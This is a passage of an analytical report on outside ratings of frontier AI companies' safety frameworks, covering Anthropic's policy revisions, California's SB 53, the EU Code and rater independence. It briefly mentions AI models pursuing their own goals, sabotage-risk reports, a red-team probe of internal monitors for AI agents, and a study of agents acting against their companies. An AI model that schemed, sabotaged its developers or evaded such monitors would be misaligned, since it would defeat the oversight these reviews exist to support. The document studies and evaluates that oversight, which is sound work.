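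Version 3.0 is a retreat on the pause, since Anthropic gave up a promise that outsiders could have held it to. Anthropic did explain the change, as companies are expected to do under the Seoul text. Karnofsky's argument about distorted judgement is strong, because a threshold is of little use if its consequences are so severe that the people who apply it can't admit a model has crossed it. But the argument better supports changing those consequences than having no firm ones.

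The published reasons do not cover every change. Williams and Freund found that version 3.0 had dropped, without explanation, radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations, an area that had been under assessment but was never a formal category. A checker who marked the whole revision as "explained" would miss these unexplained removals.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower of the policy's two thresholds for automating AI research, but that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing that threshold would have obliged the company to explain how it had reduced the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the two thresholds with one based on the higher of them. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so the public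 lost less information than one might assume from the timing.

An earlier revision looks more like a correction. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of tests three days after the policy's three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It explained that the short interval had led to rushed tests, which makes relaxing the deadline after missing it less suspicious. SaferAI later gave the company 100% for how often it repeats its tests, even with the longer interval.

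Williams and Freund came to view version 3.0 more favourably, mainly because of the Roadmap and the Risk Reports. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without adding anything in return. They also noted that Anthropic largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and the policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only in narrow circumstances.

### The later versions and SaferAI's score

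Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes what changed:

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarifies the threshold for automating AI research and states that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
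| 3.3 | 26 May | Revises the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Revises the research threshold again, requires disclosure of redactions, and guarantees unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

Some of these changes strengthen outside scrutiny, but the one on unredacted reports narrows internal access. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. The reason is plausible, but a checker should still record the change as a reduction in access. Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December 2026, still lists version 3.4 as current.

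In version 3.4, Anthropic firmly promises to delay development and deployment in only two situations, both involving models that can automate the work of top research teams. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors. In the second, all competitors with such models can show strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Outsiders would usually know even less, so a broken promise would be hard to detect.

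Anthropic can also pause when its policy doesn't require it. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Critics who expected version 3.0 to rule out pauses in practice were too pessimistic. But the announcement doesn't restore what the company removed, because no published rule specifies when such a pause must begin or how long it must last.

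SaferAI's score of 34% for Anthropic applies to version 2.2, so it reflects none of this. Stelling and colleagues mention version 3.0 in their paper but did not score it, since it came out after their assessment closed. A new assessment would probably lower the marks for pausing and for specifying future safeguards in advance, and might raise those for reporting on risk. It isn't obvious whether the total would rise or fall.

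Rescoring would also take more work than it does after an ordinary update. Anthropic provides marked-up comparisons for its smaller revisions, but not for version 3.0, which rewrote the whole document. The change log for that version mostly just links to the company's explanation. Anyone who wants a full list of the differences has to compare the two texts or rely on someone who has, such as Williams and Freund.

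### How SB 53 and the EU Code changed what there is to rate

When the companies signed at Seoul, publishing a framework was voluntary. Some of them now have legal duties as well. These are the main rules in force at the end of 2026:

| | Seoul commitments | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | The twenty signatories | The largest frontier developers | Companies that signed the Code and whose models carry systemic risk |
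| The framework | Publish it | Publish it and follow it | Give it to the EU's AI Office, and publish a summary where necessary |
| When the framework changes | Publish the reasons | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change | Include a change log that explains how and why, with a version number and date |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation | Fines under the AI Act |

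The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models also apply to companies that have not signed the Code, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission could impose fines from August 2026. SB 53 was not yet in force when xAI and Google DeepMind made their 2025 revisions, so it did not require them to justify the changes. If SB 53 covers either company, making similar changes now without justifying them could violate the law as well as depart from the Seoul text.

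The new duties let checkers look for the justification and see whether it covers each material change. Checkers still have to judge whether it makes sense, because requiring a company to give reasons doesn't ensure that the reasons are good. SB 53 also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, and Williams and Freund consider the contents of Anthropic's Risk Reports broadly consistent with these and with the reports that the EU Code calls for.

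Fines could also make frameworks vaguer, since a company that writes "may" instead of "will" runs little risk of a penalty. Stelling and colleagues recognise that detailed commitments can expose a company to legal liability, but they regard this as part of the accountability a framework should provide. If discretionary language becomes more common after 2026, raters should consider the law as a possible cause.

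Separate compliance documents are a more immediate complication. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as part of how it meets the requirements of SB 53, the EU Code and New York's RAISE Act. The two documents differ in scope. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense in the scaling policy and addresses elsewhere the definitions in laws such as SB 53.

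Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's scaling policy and left out its compliance framework because they considered the scaling policy more comprehensive. That made sense for judging what Anthropic had promised overall, but the company's legal exposure probably depends mainly on the compliance framework, so the 34% score is a poor guide to what California could enforce. Anthropic may also be able to weaken its voluntary policy without being legally required to justify the change. OpenAI has a similar pair of documents, and its dispute with The Midas Project over missing risk tiers was partly about which one counted.

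Raters therefore need to decide whether they are assessing a company's voluntary policy, its legal framework or both. Combining them covers the company's commitments most fully, but the rater then has to decide how to handle conflicts between the two. Scoring them separately is more work but probably more useful, because readers can see which promises the company can be penalized for breaking.

### How to date a rating

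Anyone who publishes or cites a rating can avoid most of these problems by recording a few facts with the score:

1. Give the version of the framework and the date it took effect. If the company doesn't number its versions, save a copy and give the date of access.
2. Give the date on which the assessment closed, which may be months before the rating came out.
3. Name the related documents that the rater left out, such as compliance frameworks and model cards.
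4. Name the edition of the scoring criteria, so that readers don't mistake a new method for a change at the company.
5. Before citing the score, check whether the company has issued a newer version. If it has, describe the score as applying to the old one until someone rescores it.

A properly dated citation for Anthropic would read: "SaferAI gave 34% to version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which was in force from 14 May 2025 to 24 February 2026. The assessment closed before version 3.0 and excluded the compliance framework, model cards and research papers." This is clumsier than "34%" alone, but readers can see that the score describes a policy Anthropic has replaced.

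It also helps to take scores from the main results table rather than the discussion. In the paper by Stelling and colleagues, xAI's risk governance score is 16% in the table but 19% in the discussion, and G42's is 38% in the table but 42% in the discussion. The discussion figures may be left over from an earlier round of scoring.

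## Why the ratings disagree and how far to trust them

SaferAI rates Meta and Google DeepMind about level, at 21% and 20%. AI Lab Watch puts Google DeepMind far ahead, at 20% to Meta's 5%, according to the overall scores that Stelling and colleagues cite. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also places Google DeepMind above Meta, with grades of C and D+.

### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

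The ratings differ mostly because SaferAI scored only the companies' frameworks, while AI Lab Watch counted any public evidence of what a company was doing. AI Lab Watch scored Google DeepMind above Meta in each of seven categories, including safety research, testing and the sharing of information about risks (13% to 0%), so Meta could not come out ahead however those categories were weighted.

Meta also gained points under SaferAI's criteria for things it wrote down. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 41% for risk modelling and Google DeepMind 13%, because Meta's framework describes a threat scenario for each catastrophe it wants to prevent, such as an AI system breaking into a fully patched corporate network without human help. Google DeepMind scored higher on covering known risks (43% to 18%) and on safeguards against misuse (40% to 25%).

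The paper also blames Google DeepMind's discretionary language, quoting its promise that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". That wording probably matters less than the paper suggests, because it comes from a passage on monitoring safeguards, an area where Google DeepMind still has the highest mark of any company.

The weights decide which of the two comes first in SaferAI's rating. These are the scores for the four dimensions:

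| Dimension | Meta | Google DeepMind | Meta's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 23% | 22% | 1 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 27% | 21% | 6 |
| Risk treatment | 20% | 27% | −7 |
| Risk governance | 15% | 11% | 4 |

With equal weights, Meta averages 21.25% and Google DeepMind 20.25%. Suppose another rater thinks safeguards matter most, and gives risk treatment 40% of the total and the other dimensions 20% each:

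- Meta: 0.2 × (23 + 27 + 15) + 0.4 × 20 = 21.0
- Google DeepMind: 0.2 × (22 + 21 + 11) + 0.4 × 27 = 21.6

Google DeepMind now leads, although neither company's text has changed. It leads whenever risk treatment gets more than about 34% of the weight and the other three dimensions share the rest equally. But different weights can't explain AI Lab Watch's score of 5% for Meta, because Meta's lowest score in any of the four dimensions is 15%, and no weighting could bring its total below that.

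Stelling and colleagues reasonably describe the ratings as complementary because they measure different things, which a headline with a single percentage hides. Together, the two ratings suggest that Google DeepMind does much more visible safety work than Meta, and that the two companies' frameworks are about equally specific. Neither total shows which company is more likely to keep its promises.

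### What could make a score wrong

A company may be more or less careful than its framework suggests, and outsiders are more likely to notice when it is less careful. Anyone could see that xAI had released Grok 4 without a model card, but outsiders can't see good internal practices that a company never describes.

SaferAI replies that its criteria cover practices a company should document publicly, so a low score shows a weak framework even where the practice is sound. Whether that is a fair test depends on what frameworks are for. Stelling and colleagues distinguish between frameworks that help a company learn how to manage risk, where flexible wording may be sensible, and frameworks that let outsiders hold it to account, where the same wording is a defect. They find that current frameworks are better suited to learning. A company could fairly defend its framework on that basis if it had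 not also committed at Seoul to accountability and public transparency.

Scoring also involves judgement, and SaferAI's paper contains some visible inconsistencies. It gives G42's promise of internal audits 10% in one passage, 25% in two others and 50% in the appendix. For risk governance as a whole, the main table and the appendix disagree about five of the twelve companies:

| Company | Governance score in the main table | Governance score in the appendix |
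|---|---|---|
| G42 | 38% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 39% |
| Microsoft | 24% | 27% |
| xAI | 16% | 19% |
| Google DeepMind | 11% | 12% |

For risk analysis and evaluation, OpenAI leads Meta by 28% to 27% in the main table, but Meta leads by 30% to 25% in the appendix. Google DeepMind's score is also lower in the appendix, at 18% instead of 21%. Giving risk treatment 40% of the total puts Google DeepMind ahead of Meta with the main table's figures, but with the appendix figures it would take a little over 43%.

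Stelling and colleagues answer that they revised the scores in review until little disagreement remained, and that readers can check the published reasons. The published reasons are the best part of this defence. Review is a weaker safeguard than having two people score the same text separately, because a reviewer who has seen the first score may give a similar one. Revising until people agree also removes the evidence of how much they disagreed at first.

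The errors have little effect on the overall results. No company's total differs by more than one point between the main table and the appendix, and the companies rank in the same order in both. They also fall into the same three groups, with Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, Magic, Naver and Cohere at the bottom, and the other seven in between. Readers can place a fair amount of trust in these groups as a description of the frameworks' text, but almost none in gaps of a point or two within a group.

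Companies may also tailor what they write to the rating criteria. SaferAI publishes its checklists, along with suggestions for improving each company's score on every criterion. A management risk committee, for example, counts for about 1.6% of the total. G42 received 90% for its committee and Google DeepMind 0%. If Google DeepMind described such a committee as fully as G42 does, its total would rise by 1.4 points and it would overtake Meta, even if the committee already existed or never refused anything.

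SaferAI acknowledges that public ratings can encourage companies to make promises mainly for reputation. These promises still have some value because critics can quote them, and breaking them can bring a penalty where California's SB 53 applies. But someone has to check whether the company kept them, and outsiders usually can't see, for example, whether a company committee meets or what it decides.

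### How independent the raters are

SaferAI scored G42's framework, which came third, after helping to write it. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI "contributed to the process of writing" the framework, but they don't identify which passages it worked on or say whether the people who helped also did the scoring. Even without favouritism, a framework written with SaferAI's advice would naturally contain what SaferAI looks for, which could explain the result.

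This also affects the peer ceiling, which SaferAI uses as evidence that companies could do better by copying one another. G42 scored 90% for a management risk committee, and the next best score was Meta's 25%. Without G42, the governance ceiling would fall by about four points on that criterion alone. Some of what SaferAI presents as existing industry practice may therefore be its own advice, although another company could still adopt it.

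SaferAI's funding is only partly public. According to a grant page on Manifund, a charitable funding platform, SaferAI could not publish a detailed list of its funders but had several institutional and private ones from the wider AI safety field. Readers therefore can't check whether any funder has a stake in a company SaferAI rates. The page also described SaferAI's work on the EU's Code of Practice and on standards in the United States and at the OECD. This work gives its staff relevant expertise, but also an interest in seeing companies adopt formal risk management.

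METR discloses more about its funding. It relies mainly on donations, has a small contract with the European AI Office, and has not accepted funding from AI companies. However, it uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models, and has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments. Its comparison of frameworks includes all five. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that the group was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". At that time, METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, within limits, but it now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

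METR also has an intellectual stake, because it developed the idea behind many of the frameworks. It offers to advise companies that are considering one, though it says that listing a policy is not an endorsement. These ties matter less for the comparison than they would for a set of grades, because METR quotes the passage behind each mark. Its history is more likely to have influenced which elements it chose to compare. In the comparison, METR checks whether a framework has thresholds, safeguards and conditions for halting, but not whether a policy built from those parts is the right way to control the risk.

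Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch without funding, an organisation or any affiliation, so no funder or client could influence the scores. But the scores depended on one person's reading of a large amount of material.

The Midas Project, a campaigning watchdog, files complaints against companies it has graded. Its incentives differ from METR's because it gains attention by finding fault and has no company access to lose.

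The four groups are also not fully independent of one another. SaferAI cites METR for the count of twelve frameworks, and both list the same six signatories as having published none. Their agreement on that count is therefore weaker confirmation than if each had searched separately.

### Have the ratings changed what companies do?

Stelling and colleagues argue that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. They cite poor evidence for this. Of their four references, one is a 1997 study of contraceptive knowledge among school pupils in Nigeria, presumably included by mistake, and the other three concern corporate social responsibility and the shaming of corporate offenders in general.

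The revisions that xAI and Google DeepMind made soon after SaferAI's July 2025 ratings also offer little evidence that companies compete for better scores, since neither company raised its score. But two cases can't show that ratings have no effect. Both companies may have drafted their changes before July, and either might have weakened its text further without the scrutiny.

Direct criticism had no obvious effect on xAI either. Stein-Perlman reported in the *AI Lab Watch* newsletter that xAI had not replied a week after a post called its new framework "dreadful". Google DeepMind did respond to SaferAI's ratings, disputing their scope.

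The raters had their clearest influence earlier, when companies were writing their frameworks. METR says many developers adopted policies built on its idea of tying safeguards to measured capabilities, and SaferAI helped G42. Raters seem to change frameworks more by helping to write them than by grading them, but helping also makes them less independent judges.

### What a reviewer with inside access could add

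Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, propose that companies let an independent outsider check whether they follow their own frameworks. The authors include staff of SaferAI and METR, and the paper lists METR among the possible reviewers, so they are not entirely disinterested. They group the evidence a reviewer could use into four kinds:

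- structural: how the company intends to govern itself, from public documents and organisation charts
- procedural: how it puts those intentions into effect, from internal reports and system documentation
- operational: how the procedures work in practice, from staff interviews and outside inquiries
- technical: the models and infrastructure themselves, including monitoring systems and code

Outside raters see mainly the public part of the structural evidence. A reviewer with access to the rest could settle some of the open disputes. OpenAI's internal documents would show whether the company had assigned the risk tiers missing from its system cards, and xAI's dated test records would show whether it had finished testing Grok 4 before release. Interviews might reveal more, since employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have not raised with senior management.

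A review of this kind checks only whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. Vague promises are also a problem. Homewood and colleagues suggest translating a framework into a list of specific controls and checking each one, but someone still has to decide what a phrase such as "when necessary" requires. If the company decides, it partly sets the standard it is judged against.

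Inside access has drawbacks. Reviewers may learn where a company's security is weak, and the paper cites a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. Companies can reduce this risk by using supervised reading rooms, logging which files a reviewer opens, and dividing the work so that no reviewer sees everything. Smaller companies may still lack the money or staff time for a review. A careless review that gives false reassurance could be worse than no review.

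How much the public would learn depends on the review's design. In the paper's minimal version, an accounting firm reads structural documents whenever the company chooses to commission a review, and the company announces only that a review took place. Outsiders would learn almost nothing new. In the most thorough version, the accounting firm works with specialists every year and uses all four kinds of evidence. The company publishes a summary report and delays certain development or deployment steps until it complies in key areas.

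By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had both promised compliance reviews. G42 committed to annual external audits. Anthropic, in a version of its policy that it has since replaced, promised a review roughly once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The wording that Stelling and colleagues quote from the two frameworks doesn't commit either company to publishing the findings, so either could keep its promise without outsiders seeing the results.

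METR has published work based on inside access, but that work does not assess compliance. In March and May 2026, METR published reviews of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and of the section on automated research in its February Risk Report. These reviews assess Anthropic's evidence and reasoning about risk, not whether the company followed its policy. In another project, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities that reading a framework could not have revealed.

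METR's *Why donate?* describes a larger pilot, the Frontier Risk Report, on the risk that AI agents used inside AI companies might act against those companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and examine non-public evidence, and METR gave each company a private report. The companies could then approve what non-public evidence METR used. The pilot shows that rival companies will give the same outside group access, but a company that controls disclosure can hold back the most awkward material. Outside groups with access also still need to trust the company. In an earlier review of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4, METR had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were in good faith.

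Until companies publish the results of compliance reviews as a matter of course, readers will depend mostly on the four outside groups, each of which answers a narrower question than "is this company safe?":

| Group | Question it answers | Evidence it uses | Output | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project | Did the original signatories fulfil the Seoul promise by the deadline? | Published frameworks and public evidence of conduct, as of February 2025 | A letter grade for each of sixteen companies | One grade mixes lateness, weak text and poor conduct |
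| METR | Which of nine common elements does each framework contain? | The text of twelve frameworks | Marks for presence, with quotations | A vague promise can earn the same mark as a firm one |
| SaferAI | How complete, specific and firm is each framework? | The text of twelve frameworks | Percentages on 65 weighted criteria, with reasons | Good practice that a company hasn't written down, and written promises that it doesn't keep |
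| AI Lab Watch | What is each company doing about extreme risks? | Any public information, up to September 2025 | Percentages for seven companies, with notes | Work done in private, and whether an action fulfils a particular promise |
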